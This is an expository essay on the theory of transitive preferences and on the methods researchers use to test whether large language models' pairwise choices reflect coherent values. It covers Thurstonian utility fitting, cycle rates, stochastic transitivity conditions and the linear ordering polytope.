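# What transitive choices do and do not show about whether a language model has coherent values

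## Rankings, utility and inconsistent choices

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Economists build most of their models of choice on this property, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether human choices have it. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers asked the same question about large language models. They ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a single numerical scale that accounts for the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) treats a good fit of such a scale as evidence that a model's preferences are coherent. Whether it is good evidence depends on what "coherent" means and on what a pattern of answers can establish.

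### From preferences to numbers

Economists define preference by a questionnaire too. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, imagine asking a person about every pair of options in some set, with three answers to pick from: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard the two as equally desirable. The answers record order and leave out strength, so a slight preference for tea and a passion for tea come out the same. Write x ≽ y when the person finds x at least as desirable as y. Osborne and Rubinstein then require two properties:

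- Completeness: for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A preference with both properties puts the options in order from best to worst, possibly with ties. Without ties, the order is a ranking.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than losing the giant panda. Having no answer is different from judging the two losses equally bad, but an answer limited to "A" or "B" doesn't show which is the case.

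A utility function u can represent a preference over a finite set of options, with x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), if and only if the preference is complete and transitive. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* (2015) define u(x) as the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If x is strictly better than y, then by transitivity x's count includes everything in y's count. It also includes x, which y's count leaves out, so x gets the higher number. Options that tie get the same number.

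Suppose a language model picks a cure for malaria (x) over a new national park (y), the park over a free museum pass (z), and the cure over the pass. The recipe gives u(x) = 3, u(y) = 2 and u(z) = 1, which reproduce every choice, but 1,000, 5 and −17 would too. Any change that keeps the order of the numbers reproduces the same choices, so the gaps between the numbers carry no information. Economists call such numbers an ordinal utility.

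If one answer changes so that the museum pass beats the cure, the three options form a cyclic triad. The numbers would then have to satisfy u(x) > u(y), u(y) > u(z) and u(z) > u(x). Together these imply u(x) > u(x), which is impossible. The counting recipe still assigns numbers, but it gives every option a 2, and this tie contradicts all three answers.

A chooser who acts on such a cycle can lose money to a money pump. Starting with x, the chooser pays a little each time to swap x for z, z for y, and y for x, and ends up with the original option and less money. A chooser who foresees all the offers can stop after the first swap, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs a different series of offers that takes money even from a chooser with foresight.

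A cycle can arise without confusion, though. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a person who judges options by three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two of them. If the criteria rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, this person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Each criterion ranks the options consistently, but the person has no single ranking that combines all three.

A utility function can fit someone's choices without being what produces them. Osborne and Rubinstein make this point about economic models in general, and add that many transitive answers are consistent with a very simple rule, such as looking only at the price.

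### When the same question gets different answers

People rarely pass a strict test of transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein ask their readers 36 questions, one for every pair among nine holiday packages described by city, hotel, food and price. Of about 1,300 sets of answers received by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity. The median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of respondents violated it in a triple where two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone rated those two as equally desirable, but these respondents compared them differently with the third.

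Each respondent saw each pair only once, so a lapse of attention and a real cycle would look the same in the data. A researcher has to repeat the questions to tell them apart, but the psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people often choose differently when they face the same two options repeatedly.

Suppose someone chooses x over y in 14 of 20 trials, y over z in 13 of 20, and z over x in 11 of 20. Transitivity applies to yes-or-no preferences, but these data are fractions. If a researcher counts every majority as a preference, the three preferences form a cycle. But a fair coin comes up heads at least 11 times in 20 tosses about 41% of the time, so the last majority may be due to chance.

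The natural quantity to study is therefore the choice probability, P(x over y), the chance that the chooser takes x when offered x and y. The choice proportion, the share of repeated trials in which the chooser takes x, is an estimate of it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, explain that this estimate assumes that one trial does not influence the next and that the choice probability stays the same throughout. Experimenters who work with people put unrelated questions between the repeats so that respondents do not simply remember their earlier choices. Preventing such influence between trials is easier with a language model, because every query can start a new conversation.

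A language model's choice probabilities also have a source that a researcher can sometimes inspect. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A random draw then picks the token that appears. One way to get a choice probability is to put the question many times and count the answers, which is what Mazeika and colleagues do. The alternative is to stop before the draw and read the probabilities directly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, took this route with five models. They showed each model two moral violations, asked which was worse, and told it to answer with "1" or "2". The choice probability was then

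P(situation 1 over situation 2) = p("1") / (p("1") + p("2")),

where p is the probability of the token. The division discards whatever probability went to other tokens, but that was very little: the two labels together held on average between 98.4% and 99.99% of the total, depending on the model. One reading of this kind does the work of a long series of repeats.

Both methods depend on decisions by the experimenter. In sampling, the experimenter sets a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before each draw. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, it will answer "A" in 60% of draws at a temperature of 1, about 69% at 0.5, and every time at zero. A low temperature can therefore make a slight preference look firm. Reading the token probabilities avoids this problem but requires access that some developers do not give, so Wasson and colleagues had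 to leave out Anthropic's Claude. They also had to switch off the models' reasoning, because the method reads the first token of the answer before any deliberation. Models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason first. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

### Changing one's mind and going in circles

A choice probability of 0.7 is not enough to tell what varies from trial to trial. The handbook chapter *Choice, preference, and utility* (2016) covers theories in which the preference stays fixed and the chooser makes errors in responding, as well as theories in which the chooser responds without error but the preference itself changes.

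Changing preferences can look like a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe Jim, a doctoral student who meets his advisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim begins to doubt her rationality, but she explains that she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the closer place.

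| Day | Her ranking, nearest first | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

She has a ranking every day. The circle appears only in the totals, and it arises as it did for the person with three criteria, with days in place of criteria.

Regenwetter and colleagues use the term variability when a chooser's preferences change over time. They distinguish it from structural inconsistency, where the preferences themselves conflict with the axioms. An advisor who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A on the same Monday would be structurally inconsistent, and a change of classroom could not explain her preferences. The totals do not always distinguish the two cases. If she had that circular preference every day but went to the other place by mistake one time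 in three, Jim would on average still count 20, 20 and 20.

Changing a language model's prompt is the closest equivalent to asking a person the same question on a different weekday. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the two options can change the probability of each answer, whereas repeated runs of the same prompt normally differ only in the random draw.

### Three meanings of "coherent values"

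Someone who attributes coherent values to a language model may be making any of three claims:

- The model's choices in one data set fit a ranking.
- One ranking holds across wordings and situations.
- The ranking guides what the model does.

Mazeika and colleagues define coherent preferences as complete and transitive, which corresponds to the claim about fit. The word "values" also suggests the other two claims, because people usually expect a value to hold across situations and to show in behavior.

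A ranking can fit a set of choices only if they are transitive, because no ranking reproduces a cycle. Transitivity does not establish that the ranking is stable or that it guides anything. For example, a program that always picks the option whose description comes first in the alphabet makes complete and transitive choices on any fixed list of distinct descriptions, and an ordinal utility fits them perfectly. But rewording the descriptions can change the ranking, and the ranking plays no part in how the program behaves on other tasks.

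A language model's ranking can depend on the order in which two options appear, which should be irrelevant. Wasson and colleagues gave five models six sets of moral violations and presented every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed which triples violated transitivity. They conclude that transitive choices are necessary but not sufficient for crediting a model with weighing moral values, since a process with no moral content could also produce transitive choices. Claims about a model's conduct need separate evidence. Mazeika and colleagues look for some by comparing their fitted utilities with the models' answers to open questions.

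A failure of transitivity would be more decisive. If no ranking fits a model's choices among certain options, the model has no ranking of those options that could hold across wordings or guide its behavior. But that inference is only as reliable as the test, and Jim at first judged that his advisor had failed a test of transitivity.

### Luce's challenge

Luce (1997) wrote in *Several Unresolved Conceptual Problems of Mathematical Psychology* that nobody knew how to combine measurement theory with statistical methods for handling noise. Measurement theorists had learned a great deal about when numerical scales exist, but on the "totally unrealistic assumption" that data contain no noise. Statisticians could handle noise, but they started from numerical data and assumed a form for the underlying structure. In practice, Luce wrote, researchers often took the more frequent choice in each pair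 as the preference and based the rest of their analysis on it.

Regenwetter and colleagues turned this complaint into a two-part challenge: restate the axiom as a probability model, then test that model on the choices with appropriate statistics. A researcher can get either part wrong independently. Jim got the restatement wrong when he took transitivity to mean that the majority choices must not form a circle, because his advisor's do even though she has a ranking every day. Someone who declares a cycle because z beat x in 11 of 20 trials has got the testing wrong, however they restated the axiom.

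Inferring a ranking from a language model's answers involves the same two tasks. The researcher has to decide which patterns of probabilities a model with a ranking could produce, then test whether the model's answers fit them. Reading token probabilities makes the testing easier, because it removes sampling error for a given prompt, but it doesn't help with the first task.

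## Fitting a utility model to a language model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues account for noisy answers by giving each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next. They fit these utilities to a language model's choice proportions, then check how well the fitted utilities predict choices that were left out of the fitting. Other researchers have since used the same procedure.

### Collecting the choices

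The procedure starts with a list of 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some address the language model as if it were a person, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Others describe events in the world, such as global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or a selection of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan.

Mazeika and colleagues present two of these outcomes as options A and B, ask which "implied state of the world" the language model would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask about each pair 20 times at a temperature of 1, ten times in each order, and average the answers into one choice proportion. This measurement is coarse, with steps of five percentage points, but in preliminary experiments more answers barely changed the fitted utilities. Changing the temperature also had little effect. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o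 mini, the mean utilities fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million questions per language model. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total, and choose them as they go:

1. Compare each outcome with two others picked at random, and fit utilities to the answers.
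2. Among the pairs not yet asked, look for those in which the two fitted utilities are close together and the two outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. Ask about up to 500 of these pairs, adding random ones if too few qualify, and fit the utilities again.
4. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The second step is meant to avoid wasting questions. Once a language model has rejected the asteroid a few times, asking it to compare the asteroid with a kayak adds almost no information, while comparing two closely ranked options can still help determine their order. For the evaluation, however, Mazeika and colleagues use randomly drawn held-out pairs.

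### The Thurstonian model

The utility model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 for comparative judgments. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². Each time an outcome appears in a choice, its utility is drawn afresh from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the outcome with the higher draw is chosen.

The draws for x and y are independent, so their difference also has a normal distribution, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Outcome x wins when the difference is above zero. This gives

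P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the two means are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, x wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the variances add up to 4, the same gap in means gives only Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the means are equal, each outcome wins half the time.

The fitting program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted proportions are as close as possible to the observed ones. Each outcome has its own mean and variance, so the program estimates 1,000 numbers from 8,965 choice proportions.

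The formula gives x more than half the choices exactly when μx is greater than μy. The variances affect only how large that majority is, so the predicted majorities always follow the order of the means. A Thurstonian model can reproduce answers that vary from trial to trial, but it must get at least one of the three pairs wrong in a circle of majorities like the one Jim counted.

### How well it fits

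Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, though an appendix lists 28 open-source ones. Their measure of scale is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and not the number of parameters. As that score goes up, three statistics change:

- Held-out accuracy rises. This is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the majority answer, and its correlation with the MMLU score is 0.76.
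- Average confidence rises, with a correlation of 0.87. Confidence is the share of answers that go to the more frequent choice in a pair.
- The probability that a triad is cyclic falls. The correlation is −0.79, with the probability on a logarithmic scale.

A simulated chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random shows what the same analysis finds when there are no preferences. Held-out accuracy was 50.3% for the random chooser and 92.0% for GPT-4o. Average confidence was 58.7% for the random chooser and 90.3% for GPT-4o. Random answers score above 50% on confidence because 20 of them seldom split evenly. The logarithms of the cycle probabilities, −0.484 and −1.61, convert to about 33% for the random chooser and 2.5% for GPT-4o.

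In the text, Mazeika and colleagues say that the probability of a cycle drops below 1% for the largest language models. GPT-4o, one of the strongest in the set, is evidently not among those. It is also unclear what they counted as a cycle. It could be a circle of three majorities or of three single answers, and ties could count in different ways. The paper refers to its Appendix C for the method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the first version and limitations in the published one. The baseline of a third suggests that some such detail matters, because three fair coins produce a cycle only a quarter of the time.

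They conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". They reason that random choices would almost never fit a utility model over so many different outcomes, so a good fit reveals an order that was already in the choices.

Later studies have found equally good fits in newer language models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven of them, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes each. One list described saving the lives of people of various religions, another people of various nationalities, and a third animals of various species. The fourth contained political policies. Accuracy on the 5% of pairs held out from fitting averaged 0.944 over the 28 combinations of language model and list, and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a single ranking describes each language model's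 choices on each list well, but they found no sign that the language models worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1 in German. For each of 48 teaching principles from a panel of experts, Autenrieth wrote one scenario in which an AI tutor follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. The 144 scenarios were few enough to ask about all 10,296 pairs, ten times each. Only 22 of 10,000 randomly drawn triads were cyclic, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of the pairs.

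That last figure covers all 10,296 pairs, and Autenrieth describes no held-out set, so it measures how well the utilities reproduce the answers they were fitted to. Held-out accuracy would probably be similar, since 288 parameters are too few to store 10,296 choice proportions, but anyone comparing this figure with held-out accuracies should note the difference.

### What accuracy leaves out

To compute accuracy, a researcher first replaces each choice proportion with its majority winner, so a pair that splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one that splits 99 to 1. If the fitted utilities predict that the language model will choose the 51% option 95% of the time, the prediction is badly wrong but still counts as correct. Because the predicted majority depends only on the means, accuracy tests the ranking but not the rest of the Thurstonian formula. Testing the formula itself requires comparing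 the predicted proportions with the observed ones.

Accuracy can also understate how well the utilities fit, because chance can decide the majority in a close pair. If a language model chooses x over y with probability 0.55, the majority of 20 answers will go to y about 25% of the time, and the answers will tie about 16% of the time. The 8% of pairs that GPT-4o's fitted utilities get wrong are therefore probably not all violations of a ranking.

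A tie has no majority to predict, so ties need their own scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change the measured accuracy considerably. In Autenrieth's data, 1,018 pairs split exactly five to five. The fitted utilities mispredicted only 742 pairs in total, so at least 276 ties must have counted as correct predictions.

A more serious limitation is that most randomly drawn pairs are easy. Two outcomes drawn at random from a ranking of 500 are 167 places apart on average, and fewer than one pair in ten is within 25 places. Held-out accuracy therefore mostly measures how a language model handles comparisons like $10 against $500,000, both of which are on Mazeika and colleagues' list. The adaptive procedure samples more close pairs during fitting, but the held-out pairs are still drawn at random.

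Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this explanation. Accuracy was highest, at 0.986, on the list about religions, where the number of people saved ran from 1 to 1,000. It was 0.934 for nationalities and 0.937 for animals, where the top-ranked outcomes saved 60, and lowest, at 0.921, for policies, which have no numbers to compare. The lists differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. But within a single religion, nationality or species, the fitted utilities followed the number saved almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Preferring to save more lives is reasonable, but a language model with only that preference would still make many of these choices predictably, and the accuracy would be little evidence of how it ranks the groups.

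### Why a varied list has few cycles

The cycle rate needs a similar correction. Suppose a language model has the ranking x, y, z and each of its three choices follows that ranking with probability p, independently of the others. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic:

- x over y, y over z, z over x. Two choices follow the ranking and one departs from it, which has probability p²(1 − p).
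- y over x, z over y, x over z. One choice follows the ranking and two depart from it, which has probability p(1 − p)².

The sum is p(1 − p)(p + 1 − p), which simplifies to p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, where the language model chooses at random, 25% of triads are cyclic, so a model with no preferences still makes transitive choices in 75% of triads. The cyclic share falls to 9% at p = 0.9 and about 1% at p = 0.99. The cycle rate also partly measures decisiveness, since two language models with the same ranking will have different cycle rates if one follows it more reliably.

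Real departures from a ranking, however, are spread unevenly over the pairs. If GPT-5.1 had departed from its fitted ranking on a random 7% of the pairs in Autenrieth's study, the formula would predict cycles in 6.7% of triads. The observed rate was 0.22%. Most of the departures must involve scenarios that are close together in the ranking, where they create few cycles because swapping two neighbors produces another ranking.

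A varied list of options makes cycles even rarer. In a cyclic triad, every option wins one comparison and loses one. If a language model always rejects the asteroid, then the kayak, the $10 and the asteroid cannot form a cycle, even if the model chooses randomly between the kayak and the $10.

An imaginary chooser sorts 500 outcomes into five classes of 100, from terrible to wonderful. It always picks the outcome from the better class, and when both outcomes are in the same class it tosses a coin for each answer. Its choices among three outcomes can form a cycle only if all three belong to one class. That is true of about 4% of triads, and about a quarter of those will be cyclic, or about 1% of all triads. The table compares this chooser, assuming randomly drawn pairs and triads, with the two sets of figures from Mazeika and colleagues.

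| Chooser | Average confidence | Accuracy | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 58.7% | 50.3% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 92.0% | 2.5% |
| Five classes, coin toss within each | about 92% | about 90% | about 1% |

The five-class chooser scores much like GPT-4o on these three statistics. Its preferences are coherent in a sense, since sorting outcomes into classes ranks them with ties. But it has no preferences among the 100 outcomes in each class, and this barely affects the statistics. Systematic cycles within the classes would barely affect them either. On a long list, at most about a quarter of triads can be cyclic, so even if the choices within every class were as cyclic as possible, only about 1% of all triads would be cyclic.

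Every principle on Autenrieth's list comes in a supportive, a neutral and a contradicting version. By the same arithmetic, a chooser that went only by these three classes, and picked at random between items in the same class, would produce cycles in about 2.7% of triads. GPT-5.1's rate was about a twelfth of that, so its choices are considerably more ordered than the three classes alone would explain.

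### Options chosen to produce a cycle

Psychologists who look for intransitive choices in people start with a theory of choice that allows cycles, then look for three options for which it predicts a cycle, rather than drawing options at random (Birnbaum 2021, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*).

One such theory holds that people pick the gamble that is more likely to give the higher prize. Butler and Pogrebna designed triples of gambles to test it, including this one, in which each gamble pays one of three equally likely amounts in pounds:

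- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

X beats Y whenever X pays 15, which is two times in three. Y beats Z whenever Z pays 5, also two times in three. Z beats X if Z pays 27, or if Z pays 5 and X pays 3, for a total probability of 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. Someone who follows the rule therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Someone who goes by the average payout prefers Z (£12.33) to X (£11) and X to Y (£10), with no cycle. The averages are close enough that no gamble is obviously the best, so people could follow either rule.

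Using triples of this design, Birnbaum found significant evidence that 7 of 22 people had intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Questions about sure amounts of money would not have revealed this, because the larger of two sure amounts is always the option more likely to give the higher prize. A person who follows the rule will therefore rank any list of such amounts perfectly.

Mazeika and colleagues chose 500 outcomes that cover a wide range of possible states of the world, as they intended, but they did not choose them to expose a particular intransitive rule. A low cycle rate on this list shows that cycles are rare among outcomes of this kind. The language model could still follow a rule that produces cycles on other options, as the rule about gambles does.

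### Explaining the trend with scale

The procedure does not guarantee the result, though. A language model answers each question separately, without seeing its earlier choices, and the prompt contains no instruction to be consistent. Fitting to random answers gave a held-out accuracy of 50.3%, so the fitting does not create the order either. If Mazeika and colleagues drew their triads from the pairs they had already asked about, those triads contain more close comparisons than random ones would, which makes a low cycle rate harder to achieve.

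Growing decisiveness partly explains the trend with scale. Confidence follows the MMLU score more closely than accuracy does, and by the p(1 − p) formula, a language model that follows the same ranking more reliably will have fewer cycles. Smaller models also tend more often to pick the same letter whichever outcome it labels, which averages out to an even split between the outcomes.

But decisiveness cannot be the whole explanation. A language model could give the same answer to a question all 20 times, for a confidence of 100%, and still have picked the answer for each pair arbitrarily. A quarter of its triads would then be cyclic, and no utility model would predict its held-out choices. Mazeika and colleagues also note that confident preferences could still be "random arrangements". So the more capable language models must be ordering the outcomes by something.

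Mazeika and colleagues take that something to be the language model's own values. A more capable language model may instead understand the descriptions better and have a better idea of how people usually judge such things. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted utilities of different language models become more alike as their MMLU scores rise, even when the models come from different developers. This finding fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. They suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, the shared order may come largely from what people have written about poverty, money and asteroids.

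The two readings are compatible, since people also get many of their values from those around them. But the readings lead to different expectations about how a language model will behave when nobody is asking it to compare two outcomes. The fit does not distinguish them, because a model that holds these values and one that only reports them when asked would give the same answers to all 8,965 pairs. Besides the answers to open questions, Mazeika and colleagues look for further evidence in choices between lotteries and in the models' internal activations.

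## Choosing a probabilistic condition that stands for transitivity

Held-out accuracy and the cycle rate measure how well a ranking fits a language model's answers. The first half of Luce's challenge is to specify which choice probabilities a chooser with transitive preferences could have, and neither measure does that.

Counting cycles can mislead as a test of transitivity, even when the chooser always has a ranking. Suppose Jim asks his advisor about one pair of meeting places on each of three days picked at random. She takes A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each, so her three answers form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. If she tossed a coin for each answer, the probability would be only 1/4.

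The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone's choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine options numbered from 0 to 101 and a person who prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle, but if they instead prefer 0 to 101, there are 100. In both cases, changing that one answer would make all the choices fit a ranking.

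Psychologists and economists have therefore proposed several conditions on the choice probabilities themselves. The same probabilities can satisfy one condition and violate another.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Take any three options for which P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 1/2. Stochastic transitivity then sets a minimum for P(x over z), and the minimum comes in three strengths:

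- Weak: P(x over z) ≥ 1/2.
- Moderate: P(x over z) ≥ the smaller of P(x over y) and P(y over z).
- Strong: P(x over z) ≥ the larger of P(x over y) and P(y over z).

Suppose a model chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose x over z at least 50% of the time, moderate at least 60%, and strong at least 80%. Probabilities that meet the strong condition therefore also meet the moderate one, and any that meet the moderate condition also meet the weak one.

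The usual references for the weak condition are Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959) and a 1965 handbook chapter by Luce and Patrick Suppes. Tversky used it in his 1969 experiments on intransitive choice. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the moderate condition to the economists John Chipman and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter version, in which P(x over z) may equal the smaller probability only if all three are equal, but no finite set of data can distinguish the two versions.

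The weak condition holds exactly when some ordinal utility u fits the majority choices, meaning that P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). It doesn't depend on the size of the majorities. If x beats y and y beats z 95% of the time each, the weak condition is still satisfied when x beats z only 51% of the time, while the moderate condition requires at least 95%.

He and Natenzon measure how much stricter the moderate condition is than the weak one by counting the orders of choice probabilities that each allows. Three options have three pairwise choice probabilities, which can be ordered by size in six ways if they all differ. When the majority choices follow a given ranking of the options, the weak condition allows all six orders, the moderate condition four and the strong condition two. With five options, the moderate condition allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that the weak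 condition allows.

The strong condition demands even more, but it can fail for ordinary reasons. Luce and Suppes credit the statistician L. J. Savage with the example of a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still cannot decide between it and the pony. The probabilities are roughly 1 for the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, 1/2 for the plain bicycle over the pony, and not much more than 1/2 for the bicycle with the bell over the pony. The strong condition would require that last probability to be roughly 1.

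Tversky and Edward Russo found the same pattern in 1969 with a task that has a correct answer. They showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the other had a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles. The strong condition would require 85% instead of 67%. Areas do have a consistent order, and the inmates violated the condition because some pairs are harder to compare.

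### When the ranking changes between choices

Jim's advisor fails all three conditions, although she has a ranking every day. Even the weak condition requires her to choose A over C at least half the time, but she does so one time in three.

This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes form a cycle even though every voter has a ranking. In Jim's case the voters are the days of the week. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* argues that a violation of the weak condition therefore cannot show that an individual's preferences are intransitive.

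What a changing ranking cannot do is break the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

We can see why by starting with a single ranking, where each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1. If x is above y and y is above z, then x is also above z, and the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two statements is true, the left side cannot exceed 1. So every ranking gives a value of at most 1, and so does any mixture of rankings, because a mixture's value is a weighted average of the values of its rankings.

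For Jim's advisor the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, exactly the maximum of 1. (Rounding the proportions to 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33 first would give 1.01 and a violation that isn't there.)

In Regenwetter and colleagues' story, Jim is then so troubled that he considers switching to his friend Bob's advisor. Bob takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majorities follow the ranking ABC, so he looks more rational than Jim, but he cannot be choosing the nearest place. If he were, he would be closer to B than to A on 10% of occasions and closer to C than to B on 10%. Whenever he is closer to C than to A, at least one of those must also be true, so he could be closer to C than to A on at most 20% of occasions. He would then take A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%. His choices give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1 in the triangle inequality, which is above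 the limit of 1.

The weak condition and the triangle inequality therefore give opposite results for each of the two advisors. *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices* (Morrison, 1963) proposed requiring both conditions. Morrison derived 42 choice models by relaxing the assumptions of Thurstone's simplest model and worked out which of nine conditions each model implies. Most of the 42 models allow violations of stochastic transitivity.

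### The linear ordering polytope

The triangle inequality is a requirement that every mixture of rankings meets. A researcher also needs to know whether there are others.

With three options, the probabilities P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(x over z) are the coordinates of a point in a cube. A chooser who always gives the same answers is at a corner, where each coordinate is 0 or 1. Six of the eight corners correspond to the possible rankings, and the other two correspond to the possible cycles. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the mixtures fill the solid that has these six points as its corners. Mathematicians call this solid the linear ordering polytope. A linear order is a ranking without ties, and a polytope is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions.

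This solid is the cube with a pyramid cut off at each of the two cycle corners. The two cuts are the triangle inequalities for x, y and z, one for each direction of the cycle, and they leave 2/3 of the cube. The weak condition removes a smaller cube at each of the same corners and leaves 3/4.

As the number of options grows, the polytope's share of the possible probabilities shrinks rapidly. With five options, the polytope covers 5% of them, while the weak condition allows 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of majorities, or about 12%. Arbitrary probabilities are therefore less likely to fit a mixture of rankings than to satisfy the weak condition, even though a mixture may contain any number of rankings with any weights.

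For up to five options, the triangle inequalities describe the polytope completely, given that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1. If all the inequalities hold, some mixture of rankings produces exactly these choice probabilities. With six or more options, the inequalities are still necessary but no longer sufficient.

An example from He and Natenzon shows what can go wrong. Take six options, a to f, and a chooser who always picks a over c, a over f, b over c, b over e, d over e and d over f. In the other pairs the choices vary. The chooser picks

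- c over d 54% of the time,
- e over a 38% of the time,
- f over b 38% of the time.

No single ranking can contain two of these three preferences. If c is above d, then a is above e, because the fixed choices put a above c and d above e. Likewise, b is above f, because they put b above c and d above f. And if e were above a and f above b, the fixed choices would complete a cycle from e to a to f to b and back to e. Since each ranking contains at most one of the three preferences, their probabilities in any mixture of rankings can add up to at most 100%, but here they add up to 130%. With suitable probabilities for the remaining pairs, the chooser therefore satisfies the moderate condition and every triangle inequality, even though no mixture of rankings produces these choices.

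The number of inequalities in a complete description grows very quickly with the number of options. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) reports 40 for five options, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488,602,996 for eight, including the inequalities that prevent negative probabilities. The paper also explains why nobody expects a short list for larger numbers of options. Such a list would provide a fast method for a problem known to be NP-hard, and so would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

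*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) avoids writing out the list by representing the rankings as paths through a network and testing whether some flow through it matches the choice probabilities. This makes it feasible to test more outcomes, but still far fewer than the 500 that Mazeika and colleagues use. With 500 outcomes, a researcher can check the triangle inequalities in any triad whose three pairs have all been asked, and can test any set of five outcomes completely. If any of these checks fails, no mixture of rankings fits all 500 outcomes, but such a mixture may not exist even if every check passes.

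### Two meanings of "random utility model"

Researchers often describe the models they fit to choices as random utility models, but the term has two uses that support very different conclusions.

In the narrow use, each option has a fixed score, and every choice adds fresh noise to it:

U(x) = u(x) + ε(x).

The noise terms are independent and all have the same distribution. If that distribution is normal, the result is a Thurstonian model with equal variances. If it is a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, the result is the Bradley–Terry model, which economists call logit. A researcher would report the fixed scores u as the chooser's utilities.

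In the general use, the utilities of the options may have any joint distribution in which ties have probability zero. An option need not have a fixed score. The utilities of two options may rise and fall together, or all the utilities may depend on the day of the week. Jim's advisor fits this model perfectly if the utility of a meeting place is its closeness to her classroom.

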